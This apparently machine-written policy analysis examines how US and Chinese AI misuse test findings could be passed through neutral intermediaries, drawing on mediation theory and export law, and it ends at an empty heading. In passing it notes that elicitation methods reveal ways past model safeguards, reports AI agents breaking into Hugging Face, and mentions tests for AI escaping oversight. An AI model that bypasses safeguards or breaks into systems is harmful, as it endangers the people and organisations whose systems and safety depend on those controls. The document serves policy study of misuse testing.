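# Neutral intermediaries for passing AI misuse findings between the United States and China

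## What AI misuse findings are and how Washington and Beijing talk about them now

An AI misuse finding is a result from testing how much an AI model could help a person cause serious harm, such as by growing a dangerous pathogen or breaking into a hospital's computers. Governments, public institutes and AI companies in the United States and China run such tests, but few of the detailed results pass between the two countries. One way to share more of them is through an intermediary, a person or body outside both governments that receives a finding from one side and passes some version of it to the other. A relay is the whole process, from the finding's owner through the intermediary to the other side.

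The obvious candidates for an intermediary are Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. An AI safety institute is a public or publicly designated body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The Report is a recurring review of the evidence by an international group of experts. An intermediary might lower the political and legal barriers that keep findings from leaving either country, but it might also remove so much detail that the findings are of little use. Judging which is more likely requires knowing what a finding consists of, who holds it, and what the two governments can already tell each other without an intermediary.

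### The layers of a finding

Most people encounter a misuse finding as a single sentence, such as "this model gives a novice no meaningful help with a biological weapon". Behind that sentence are seven layers of information, and some are much easier to share than others.

In a hypothetical biological test, the testers first record the *model tested*, including its version and whether its safeguards were on, because a company may hold a copy without refusals that the public never sees. They then define the *threat imagined*, say one person with a year of university biology, a few thousand dollars and no accomplices. A test built around a state laboratory would look different. Because it would be dangerous for volunteers to culture a pathogen, the testers choose *tasks* that stand in for the real thing. The volunteers might grow a harmless organism by a similar protocol, for example. The testers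 then use *elicitation*, meaning prompting, tools and training that draw out the most a model can do. They may switch off its refusals, connect it to a search engine, or train it further on biology papers.

The next part of a finding is its *scores*. In a test with volunteers, the main score of interest is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Suppose 20 volunteers work with the model and 20 with an ordinary internet connection, and 8 and 5 of them succeed, respectively. Uplift is then 8/20 − 5/20 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is √(0.4 × 0.6/20 + 0.25 × 0.75/20), about 0.146, so the result is consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a very large benefit. Recipients therefore need the group sizes to interpret the 15-point figure.

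A *threshold judgement* is a verdict that the model has or has not reached a stated level of dangerous capability. It requires a number, but also a decision about where the line lies and how much doubt to tolerate. The bottom layer is the *raw transcripts*, the full record of what people typed and what the model produced, which let an outsider check everything above them. A cyber test has the same layers but often no volunteers, because the model itself tries to break into a copy of a network.

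A layer of a finding can be hard to hand over because it is dangerous in itself or because a government or company keeps it secret.

| Layer | Dangerous? | Secret? | Commercial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Rarely | If access came on classified terms | Yes, before release |
| Threat imagined | Somewhat, as a worked-out plan | Often, if it draws on intelligence | Rarely |
| Tasks | Yes: they point to the hard steps | Yes, if the test set is classified | Sometimes |
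| Elicitation | Yes: it shows a way past safeguards | Sometimes | Yes: company tools and training methods |
| Scores | Little as an average, more task by task | If the test set is classified | Somewhat |
| Threshold judgement | Little | If the threshold is classified | Somewhat: it can affect a launch |
| Raw transcripts | Yes | Often | Yes |

The threshold judgement is the easiest layer to pass on, but on its own it is among the least informative. A "below the threshold" verdict may mean that the model cannot do the task or that the testers did not try hard, and the recipient would need the elicitation layer to know which.

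Even a finding's conclusion cannot always be shared. An executive order of June 2026 sets up a classified benchmark, led by the national security agencies, for deciding which models count as having advanced cyber capabilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the benchmark is secret because its thresholds could reveal something about American cyber offence and defence. Asia Society's analysts, who surveyed the agencies on both sides, think nuclear, biological and similar risks could be the easiest subjects for early technical exchange, since neither government wants such capabilities to reach third parties. They consider cyber especially sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. That seems right, though the most useful details of a biological finding are also the most dangerous to write down.

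### Who produces findings, and what they can decide

The main civilian tester in the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. CAISI can make recommendations, but it cannot license a model or delay a release. It also has limited control over its own publications. According to Asia Society, administration officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to pause its public evaluation reports while they put the executive order into effect. Two months earlier, the White House had pushed out CAISI's new head four days into the job. Anyone hoping to relay a CAISI finding would therefore need to know who above CAISI has to approve it.

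The National Security Agency (NSA) has cyber expertise and considerable bureaucratic influence, but the agencies with the strongest security powers were not set up to test commercial models. Under the June order, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The Energy Department has the longest experience with classified tests. Since April 2024, its nuclear security arm and the national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risk in a Top Secret setting. That work does not cover biology or cyber, but it produced classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous nuclear requests. The method behind them is going to other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This matters for any relay because a defensive technique could be shared while the test results stayed secret.

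The laboratories hold the models, the elicitation methods and most of the transcripts, and they decide what to release. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Anthropic, for example, kept its Mythos model from the public so that hackers could not exploit it. Washington has one blunt tool, export control law, which the Commerce Department has already used to bar foreign nationals from another Anthropic model, Fable 5. The same law may also limit what a laboratory can tell a foreign institute.

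The Chinese body most like CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), works differently. It is a network of existing institutions, launched in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main function was to represent China in international AI discussions and that it did not test frontier models itself. Its leaders credibly claim government support, though the exact relationship is unclear. CnAISDA could plausibly receive a misuse finding and pass it to influential people, but it produces no findings of its own and cannot commit the government to act on one.

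Several of its members do test models, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their evaluations range from content that might harm China's image to whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality and nature of these tests are sometimes unclear. The Beijing Academy is also on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier AI risks with Concordia AI, which Asia Society calls the most active connector in unofficial expert dialogues between the two safety communities. These bodies have technical standing but no authority to negotiate.

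In China, the ministries hold the authority. Unlike CAISI, the Cyberspace Administration of China requires generative AI services to go through its filing and registration system and developers of large models to provide security assessments, but it mainly handles online information and data. The ministries of public security and state security cover cybercrime and intelligence, while the foreign ministry represents China abroad but lacks the technical staff to assess a model. In September 2025, China's national cybersecurity standards committee and its emergency response centre issued a revised AI Safety Governance Framework that covers cyber, biological and chemical misuse and grades risks. The framework is the closest China has to an official set of frontier risk levels, so an American judgement about a risk threshold would most likely be translated into its terms.

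Asia Society calls the pattern on both sides an "expertise-authority gap". As a result, a misuse finding has no natural recipient. The people in Shanghai who could understand CAISI's scores have no power over a model's release, and the officials with that power would need someone to explain the scores. American officials, including CAISI's, have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at conferences that both attended.

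### The direct channel

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese one. In November of that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended when the administration changed in Washington. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, since generalist diplomats ran the channel and nobody with technical capacity or authority over frontier models had a stake in it. The new president's lack of attachment to his predecessor's project might be enough to explain it. The channel's successor has the same staffing weakness.

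Trump and Xi agreed to a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026. It took shape in the trade talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, neither of whom runs a body that tests AI models. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, which carries a statement from China's commerce ministry, the two men set up the dialogue and had held a first session by the end of September.

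The most relevant text comes from Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' versions, which nearly match. Both describe a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese government "in" November. The White House also writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text has "AI". The dialogue and the incident line together make up the direct channel.

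The written agreement gives no further detail. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out at once that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the line or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* was still asking whether the text defined an incident and who staffed each end of the line.

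Outside experts have suggested what the line might cover and how it might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. This is plausible, since in the months before, agents built on OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia had reported a breach of a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the line to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought technical staff would have to run the line, perhaps from existing safety institutes.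 These are informed guesses that neither government has adopted.

Testing first came up on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech in New York that the United States expected to exchange best practices with China for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is the closest any official has come to discussing misuse findings, but it was only the American expectation, stated in prepared remarks.

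Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The White House had not yet published its own account when NDTV reported on the meeting. When a reporter asked what minimal safeguards would mean, Trump answered that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech outlet iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day he announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but reporters could find no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions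 that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

Not everyone expects the channel to grow. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that the chance of AI safety talks had probably narrowed after a scandal over Nvidia chips, because Beijing saw an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom it could talk to. Preparations continued, however. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the confirmed date of the next session, but it was published beforehand and cannot show whether the session took place or what came of it. Trump has since said that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according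 to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), which mentions no AI agenda.

Suppose CAISI finds that a freely downloadable model gives a novice real help with one difficult step in making a pathogen. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so the finding would not trigger the incident line under any of the definitions above. An exchange of testing practices might cover how CAISI designs its tasks and approaches elicitation without mentioning the model or its scores. The dialogue itself could take up the result. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent has suggested that the dialogue might address the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. But the September text does not require either side to share results. It also names nobody to receive them and has no rule for protecting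 a sensitive result once the other government has it.

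## Deciding between publishing, telling directly and using an intermediary

The direct channel does not oblige CAISI to tell Beijing about its pathogen finding, so the easiest course is to say nothing. If CAISI wants the Chinese side to know, it can publish the result, tell Chinese officials, raise it among experts at an unofficial meeting, or give it to a neutral body to pass on. Using an intermediary takes longer and loses detail, so CAISI should first consider what the other three routes would achieve.

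### Four routes for one finding

Publication reaches everyone at once, including anyone who wants to make the pathogen. A careful owner therefore publishes the threshold judgement, perhaps with an average score, and withholds the tasks and the elicitation methods. Even limited disclosure can move a government. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, treat that announcement as the turning point for restarting US-China talks on AI risk. But China could not check the claim. Anthropic shared the model with defenders through Project Glasswing, which has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries but has no Chinese member. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

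The political consequences of publishing depend on whose model the finding concerns. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. They take this as a sign that China's open models are riskier, but an official in Beijing could just as well take it as an argument for restricting Chinese companies. Chinese publications meet the same suspicion. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University, writes that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned Claude internally. Xiao lists the episode among the signs that distrust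 has spread into AI security. CAISI may not be free to publish at all while the reported pause on its evaluation reports lasts.

Telling Chinese officials directly keeps the finding out of the newspapers and lets the owner include more of it. Bessent said that the incident line would let either side warn the other promptly, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), but a test result would have to wait for the next session of the dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander would limit those sessions to exchanging methods, with neither side giving anything up in return for what it hears, and perhaps add a promise to call between sessions when something urgent happens.

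If the sender tells the other country directly, critics at home can accuse it of helping a rival. Triolo has called Chinese access to the strongest American models "politically radioactive", even for defensive work, and a detailed cyber finding might draw a similar reaction. The finding also arrives amid the two governments' other disputes. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A warning about a Chinese model delivered that week could easily have looked like part of that dispute.

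Delegates may be unable to keep technical findings separate from politics. MacCarthy and Schonander say that in Geneva in 2024 American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. Asia Society's account suggests the American side was less expert, with generalist diplomats running the channel. In either case, the two delegations could not have gone through a set of test scores together.

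Unofficial dialogues, often called Track 2, bring together scholars, scientists and former officials who cannot commit their governments. The Brookings Institution and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua have run one on AI and international security since October 2019, and it had held 14 rounds by June 2026. According to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), it has produced project reports and three reports on terminology. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series for senior scientists from China and the West, says it met in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025.

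These meetings publish general recommendations about institutions rather than results about models. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, urged states to encourage AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and support research on independent verification. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes the participants' proposals, under which developers would have to show their own authorities that a system does not cross agreed red lines. Participants may tell each other more in private, but a listener who cannot cite a result will struggle to get a ministry to act on it.

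The dialogues can still feed official talks. MacCarthy and Schonander credit the Brookings-Tsinghua rounds with helping to lay the groundwork for the Geneva meeting, which took place four and a half years after the first round. The participants bear nearly all the risk, because governments can disown the dialogues. Xiao writes that American and Chinese researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and need to be able to talk without fearing trouble for their institutions or their own future travel. She recommends online platforms and meetings in third countries. Her centre co-hosts one of the dialogues, so she has a stake in the format, but the worry is credible. A scientist who brought an unpublished CAISI result to such a meeting would have more to fear than most.

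A neutral body's staff see enough of the finding to judge it, while the other government gets a shorter version, often along with everyone else. The International AI Safety Report is the most developed example. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes an advisory panel with nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU, and more than 100 contributing experts who had full discretion over the content. This route is slow. The 2026 edition came out in February, so a result obtained in March would have to wait for a later publication.

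Using a neutral intermediary also carries political risk for Washington. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. A US agency that gave findings to an international panel that same month would risk being questioned by the White House. Keeping the contact technical might make it acceptable. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a large international meeting on AI governance in 2026 at which the United States took part at working level, through a White House science adviser.

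### What an intermediary can add

An intermediary's most obvious service is to hide the source of a finding, but this can easily fail. Very few bodies run serious biological or cyber tests, so if the finding concerns an unreleased American model, Beijing will guess that it came from the developer or from a government tester with early access. Concealment works much better for a model that anyone can download, since the tester could be a university, a company or an institute in any of a dozen countries.

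Deniability requires less than hiding the source. The recipient can know where a finding came from, as long as the owner can truthfully tell its own legislature that it gave nothing to the other government. Officials on both sides would probably value this service most, and a neutral body provides it just by existing, without any special handling of the message.

An intermediary can also combine several findings into one statement so that nobody can pick out a single source or model. The combined findings can show something that no single finding does. In the hypothetical volunteer test, the uplift was 15 points with a standard error of about 0.146. If three institutes each ran that test and got the same result, the pooled standard error would fall to 0.146/√3, or about 0.084. Each result alone could be chance, but together they would be close to evidence of real uplift. Pooling is valid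 only if the institutes used comparable tasks and elicitation, which they would have to reveal at least to the intermediary.

Vouching means that someone competent has examined the parts of a finding that the recipient cannot see. If a result is reported only as "below the threshold", a statement that independent specialists read the transcripts and thought the elicitation thorough would resolve much of the doubt about it. The finding's owner cannot vouch for it, because a recipient who distrusts the finding will also distrust the owner's assessment of it.

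Finally, the two countries need a forum that both will join. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that the international network of AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024, left China out. China has since launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Xiao reports some in Washington see as a response to an American initiative. Forums that include both countries tend to be large and have broad agendas. In the consultations before the meeting that Brookings describes, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A biological test result would have to compete with other priorities for attention in such a forum.

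### Why processing cannot improve a finding

Most of what an intermediary does to a finding on the way, such as rounding a score or dropping the tasks, is what theorists call garbling: processing that can remove information from a message but cannot add any. Write s for the original finding and m for the message that comes out. The message may depend on s and on chance, but it has no other connection with the truth:

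P(m | truth) = Σₛ P(m | s) × P(s | truth)

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved that a person who sees s can do at least as well as a person who sees only m, a garbled version of s, whatever decision they face and whatever they want from it. The person with s could always garble it themselves and act on the result. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one source is at least as useful as another for every possible decision, the second is equivalent to a garbled version of the first.

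Passing a finding through an intermediary can make it much less accurate. Suppose a test correctly classifies models as dangerous or safe nine times in ten, and an intermediary working from a poor summary reverses the verdict one time in five. The recipient then gets the right verdict with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and cannot recover the lost accuracy, however skilled they are.

But Blackwell's result compares a finding with a processed version of the same finding, so it is not an argument against intermediaries. An intermediary that pools three tests or reads the transcripts adds information that is not in s. More importantly, the theorem assumes the owner would have sent s. The fair comparison is with what the owner would have shared without the intermediary, which for most detailed findings is nothing.

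A toy calculation shows how much even a one-bit message can help. Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the recipient chooses a response as close to it as possible, with a loss equal to the square of the error. With no information, the best response is 1/2 and the expected loss is 1/12, about 0.083. If an intermediary truthfully reports only whether the danger is above or below 1/2, the recipient responds with 3/4 or 1/4, and the expected loss falls by three quarters to 1/48, about 0.021.

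In the same example, a crude relay does worse than no intermediary only if the owner was already likely to share the whole finding directly. If the owner would have done so with probability q and otherwise stayed silent, the expected loss without an intermediary is (1 − q)/12, which is smaller than the relay's 1/48 only when q is above 3/4. Real losses are not exactly quadratic, so the 3/4 threshold is only illustrative, but the owner still needs an honest estimate of q before choosing.

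### When blurring makes a sender more candid

That calculation assumed an honest sender, but the sender often has reasons to exaggerate. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) worked out how far a mediator can help in that case, using a model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. The danger θ is again equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and only the sender knows it. The receiver wants a response equal to θ, while the sender wants θ + b, where b is the sender's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual response and the one it wants. Sending a message does not itself change either side's loss, and the receiver cannot check whether the message is true.

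An American finding about a Chinese open model fits this fairly well. Almost all of China's models are open, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, and Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as a way of holding back its industry. It will therefore assume that CAISI wants a harsher response than the danger deserves. A company reporting on its own model has the opposite bias, and the same calculation applies in reverse.

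If b = 1/4 and the sender tries to say honestly whether θ is below or above 1/6, the receiver responds to "low" with 1/12 and to "high" with 7/12, the midpoints of the two ranges. But a sender whose finding is exactly 1/6 wants a response of 5/12, which is closer to 7/12, so it says "high". Senders a little below 1/6 do the same. Knowing this, the receiver responds to "low" with an even smaller number, which leads more senders to say "high". In general, the cut-off settles at 1/2 − 2b. At b = 1/10 it is 0.3, so the message carries some information. At b = 1/4 it is zero, so every sender says "high", the receiver learns nothing, and the expected squared error is 1/12, the same as with no message.

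The best mediator stops this slide by deliberately blurring the report. The sender tells the mediator θ in private. If θ is below 1/6, the mediator recommends a response of 1/4. If θ is above 1/6, it recommends 7/12 with probability 9/10 and 1/4 with probability 1/10. A receiver who hears "1/4" knows that the mediator might be playing down a dangerous model, so it does not lower its response to 1/12. The average danger behind that recommendation is exactly 1/4, so the receiver does best to follow it. A sender at 1/6 wants a response of 5/12, which is equally far from 1/4 and 7/12, and every sender below 1/6 prefers to report truthfully that the danger is small.

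With a mediator, the receiver's expected squared error falls from 1/12 to 1/16 when the bias b is 1/4. Goltsman and colleagues prove that no mediator can reduce this error below b(1 − b)/3, which is 1/16 at that bias, and that the sender also gains on average. The table gives the receiver's error for several biases, and smaller is better.

| Sender's bias | One direct message | Longer direct talk | Best mediator |
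|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 1/4 | 0.083 | Between 0.063 and 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 2/5 | 0.083 | No informative talk known | 0.080 |
| 1/2 or more | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

A mediator improves only modestly on direct talk. For biases up to 1/8, two rounds of direct conversation do as well as the mediator. Above about 0.35, nobody has found a form of direct talk that conveys anything, but even the best mediator cuts the error by less than a tenth, and from 1/2 it doesn't help at all. The mediator's advantage is clearest between 1/8 and about 0.35, where two governments distrust each other's motives a good deal but still want roughly the same thing. Findings about biological misuse by terrorists might fall in that range, but American findings about Chinese cyber operators almost certainly do not.

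An arbitrator who could bind the receiver to a response would reduce the error further, to 1/24 at b = 1/4. But *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) starts from the observation that such enforcement is usually not feasible in international disputes, and no one will give Singapore or a UN panel the power to restrict Chinese models.

### Whether a real intermediary could do this

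The mediator in the theoretical model has no interests of its own and always follows its rule. In practice, a scientist at a neutral institute who received a finding that an AI model is very dangerous would have to consult a random number generator and, one time in ten, send the other government a reassuring message. No serious institute would do this, and none could defend it afterwards. If the receiving government suspects that the institute won't really randomize, it will again take a reassuring message to mean that the danger is low, and the sender will go back to exaggerating.

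Real intermediaries make findings less precise by replacing scores with broad categories or leaving things out. In the model this adds nothing, because the sender could have done it without help, and Goltsman and colleagues make this point about a mediator that merely relays or censors. They note an exception when both parties hold private information, because a mediator may then need both reports to know what to censor. For example, an institute holding American and Chinese test results for the same AI model could report only whether they agreed, which neither side could do alone. Combining results might also imitate the random blur, since a recipient could not tell how far one alarming result had moved the combined statement, but a model with one sender cannot show how well that would work.

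The sender in the model also knows θ exactly, which CAISI, with 40 volunteers, would not. Its uncertainty adds to the error on every route, and an intermediary can remove it only by bringing in more tests. Because sending a message carries no penalty in the model, the only obstacle there is motive. A real owner may stay silent because of the law, or because a published result would embarrass it, even when the recipient would have believed the finding. Xiao holds that the main obstacles to cooperation on misuse are less technical than political. If she is right about misuse findings too, deniability will do more good than any amount of blurring, and even a very plain message could be worth having if it is sent deniably.

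### Why a neutral intermediary may not be believed

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that it is a mistake to look for an intermediary with no stake in the outcome. In his model, one side holds something and does not know whether its opponent would fight for it. A mediator has private but fallible information about this. If the mediator says the opponent will fight, the first side concedes more and war becomes less likely, while saying the opponent is bluffing has the opposite effect. A mediator who cares only about peace therefore has reason to say the opponent will fight whatever the information suggests, and a side that understands this ignores the mediator.

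A mediator's warning is more credible if the mediator is partly on the listener's side, because such a mediator would tell the listener if a concession were unnecessary. But it must not be so partisan that it would hide a real threat. In one of Kydd's two examples, the American secretary of state Alexander Haig, who sympathised with Britain, warned Argentina's generals in 1982 that Britain would fight for the Falklands. The warning was true, but General Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In the other, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin, whose country was known to favour Serbia, persuaded Serbia in 1999 to take a NATO invasion seriously. Two cases prove little, and Kydd himself points to a rival account of the Serbian case in which Russia was no longer aligned with Milosevic and the invasion threat hardly mattered. He also cites a study that links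 neutral interventions with longer conflicts than biased ones, though neutral parties may end up with the harder conflicts.

The argument raises a problem for neutral intermediaries that pass on misuse findings. A body that wants only to prevent catastrophe has reason to pass on every alarm and play down every reassurance. Beijing would therefore discount its warning about a Chinese open model, but would take the same warning much more seriously from a body that wanted Chinese open models to stay available.

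There are good replies to Kydd's case for a biased mediator. His mediator reports on an opponent's resolve, which nobody can inspect, whereas a recipient can download an open model and rerun at least part of the test. This and other practical checks weaken his case considerably, though they don't help with findings about unreleased models. Kydd's mediator also gives its advice only once. A standing body that publishes every year has more reason to be accurate, because it will lose readers if its alarms keep proving false. Kydd returned to the problem in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006) to look for conditions under which mediators with no intrinsic commitment to honesty can still be credible. His earlier article also allows for a mediator who sides with one party on one issue and with the other party on another. An institute that shared Beijing's attachment to open models and Washington's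 alarm about pathogens might qualify.

Kydd makes two other points that are harder to answer. First, a mediator does not prevent bluffing, because a sender with a reason to mislead the other side has the same reason to mislead the mediator. Theorists use the blurring rule to get around this, but Kydd objects that it treats the mediator as an automaton, which will let a conflict happen even when it knows enough to prevent one. Second, good mediators are rare, because whoever is closest to the listener may have the least new information about the opponent. CAISI would be most reluctant to give its findings to the bodies that Beijing would more readily believe.

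## Checking whether the law lets a finding travel through a third country

Suppose CAISI passes a finding to China through Singapore's institute, a body Beijing would believe. American export law could still restrict the transfer, because it also covers *re-export*, the passing of controlled items or technical information from one foreign country to another. Singapore has its own secrecy and export laws, and China limits what its researchers may send abroad.

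### Classified and company secrets

CAISI would check classification first, because an export licence cannot override it. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on national security secrets, the agency that classified the information controls its release, and any other agency with a copy needs that agency's consent to pass it on. A result from the new classified cyber benchmark would therefore need one approval to be shown to Singapore and another for Singapore to show it to China.

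The same order lets an agency classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new. CAISI could therefore be allowed to release three results separately but not its own summary of them. A foreign institute that combined the three would not be bound by this rule, so letting the intermediary do this has a small legal advantage.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority, so CAISI would need a laboratory's consent to pass on its elicitation methods or the scores of an unreleased model. Neither CAISI nor the laboratories appear to have published the full terms of their testing arrangements, so outsiders cannot tell whether those terms allow sharing with a foreign institute. Because the arrangements are voluntary, a laboratory that disliked how CAISI used its results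 could also stop cooperating, which would worry CAISI even where the law allowed the disclosure.

The reported pause on CAISI's evaluation reports is an instruction from officials, not a legal prohibition, and they could lift it quickly.

### Which parts of a finding count as technology

The Export Administration Regulations apply to goods, software and "technology". *Technology Definitions*, a reference page from the Pentagon's technology security office (DTSA), defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item, in any form from a blueprint to a conversation. The regulations generally don't cover information outside that definition, according to *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the current text from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces them.

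A judgement such as "this model is below the threshold" almost certainly isn't "technology" under US export law, because nobody needs it to build anything. The same is true of an average uplift score and the group sizes behind it. More detailed findings might count as technology. A biological transcript might contain a working protocol for producing a toxin on the Commerce Department's control list, and a cyber elicitation method might teach someone to write attack code. No published ruling appears to apply the definition of technology to misuse findings, but export law probably isn't what stops American officials from giving Beijing a threshold judgement alone.

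Much of the technology that the regulations cover isn't on any control list and can go to most recipients in China without a licence, but recipients on the Entity List are an exception. An ordinary, unlisted test script could go to a Chinese university that isn't under restrictions, but sending it to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence would normally require a licence, whether it was sent from California or Singapore.

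Sharing a finding can raise concerns even when the law doesn't restrict it. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) distinguishes proliferation, the spread of know-how for building more dangerous systems, from unintended disclosure of how capable a country's systems are. A threshold judgement could reveal those capabilities without breaking any export rule. The paper's list of lower-risk topics for unofficial dialogues includes general pathways to misuse and lessons from running dangerous-capability tests, but it includes technical detail only on tests for capabilities that could help an AI system escape oversight. An official who followed that list would share much less than the law allows.

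### The dispute over model outputs

Raw transcripts raise the question of whether a model's replies to a foreigner are an export, which no court has answered. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic drew public attention to this question. The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for something. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the order, a statute on interim controls for emerging technologies and a regulation that allows such letters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, while the order covered every foreign national.

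That essay argues that letting someone use a model is not an export of it. The test in export law is whether technology is "released," and a user who types a prompt never sees the model's weights or source code. The Bureau said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Commerce might reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of the answers. According to the essay, that argument is doubtful because the regulations let foreign nationals in the United States receive compiled software, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

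The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested a narrower theory that matters more to a relay. Under it, an individual answer could itself be technology if it contains information necessary for developing a controlled item. The Anthropic order did not rely on this theory, which would be difficult to apply to most chatbot answers. But it is hard to see a counterargument when a transcript contains a working toxin protocol.

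On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued over the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did so after Anthropic made commitments that DW says included proactively finding and fixing security risks. The withdrawal may leave the court with nothing to decide.

Commerce can still send such letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department had used them fairly regularly for chip exports, but never so broadly. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, said the letters need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that developers and their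 customers are concerned about the government's readiness to intervene. A laboratory that lawfully gave a neutral institute its test results could receive a letter the following week barring it from sharing the next batch, so its lawyers have reason to advise against sharing even where no rule forbids it.

### A test method sent to Singapore for China

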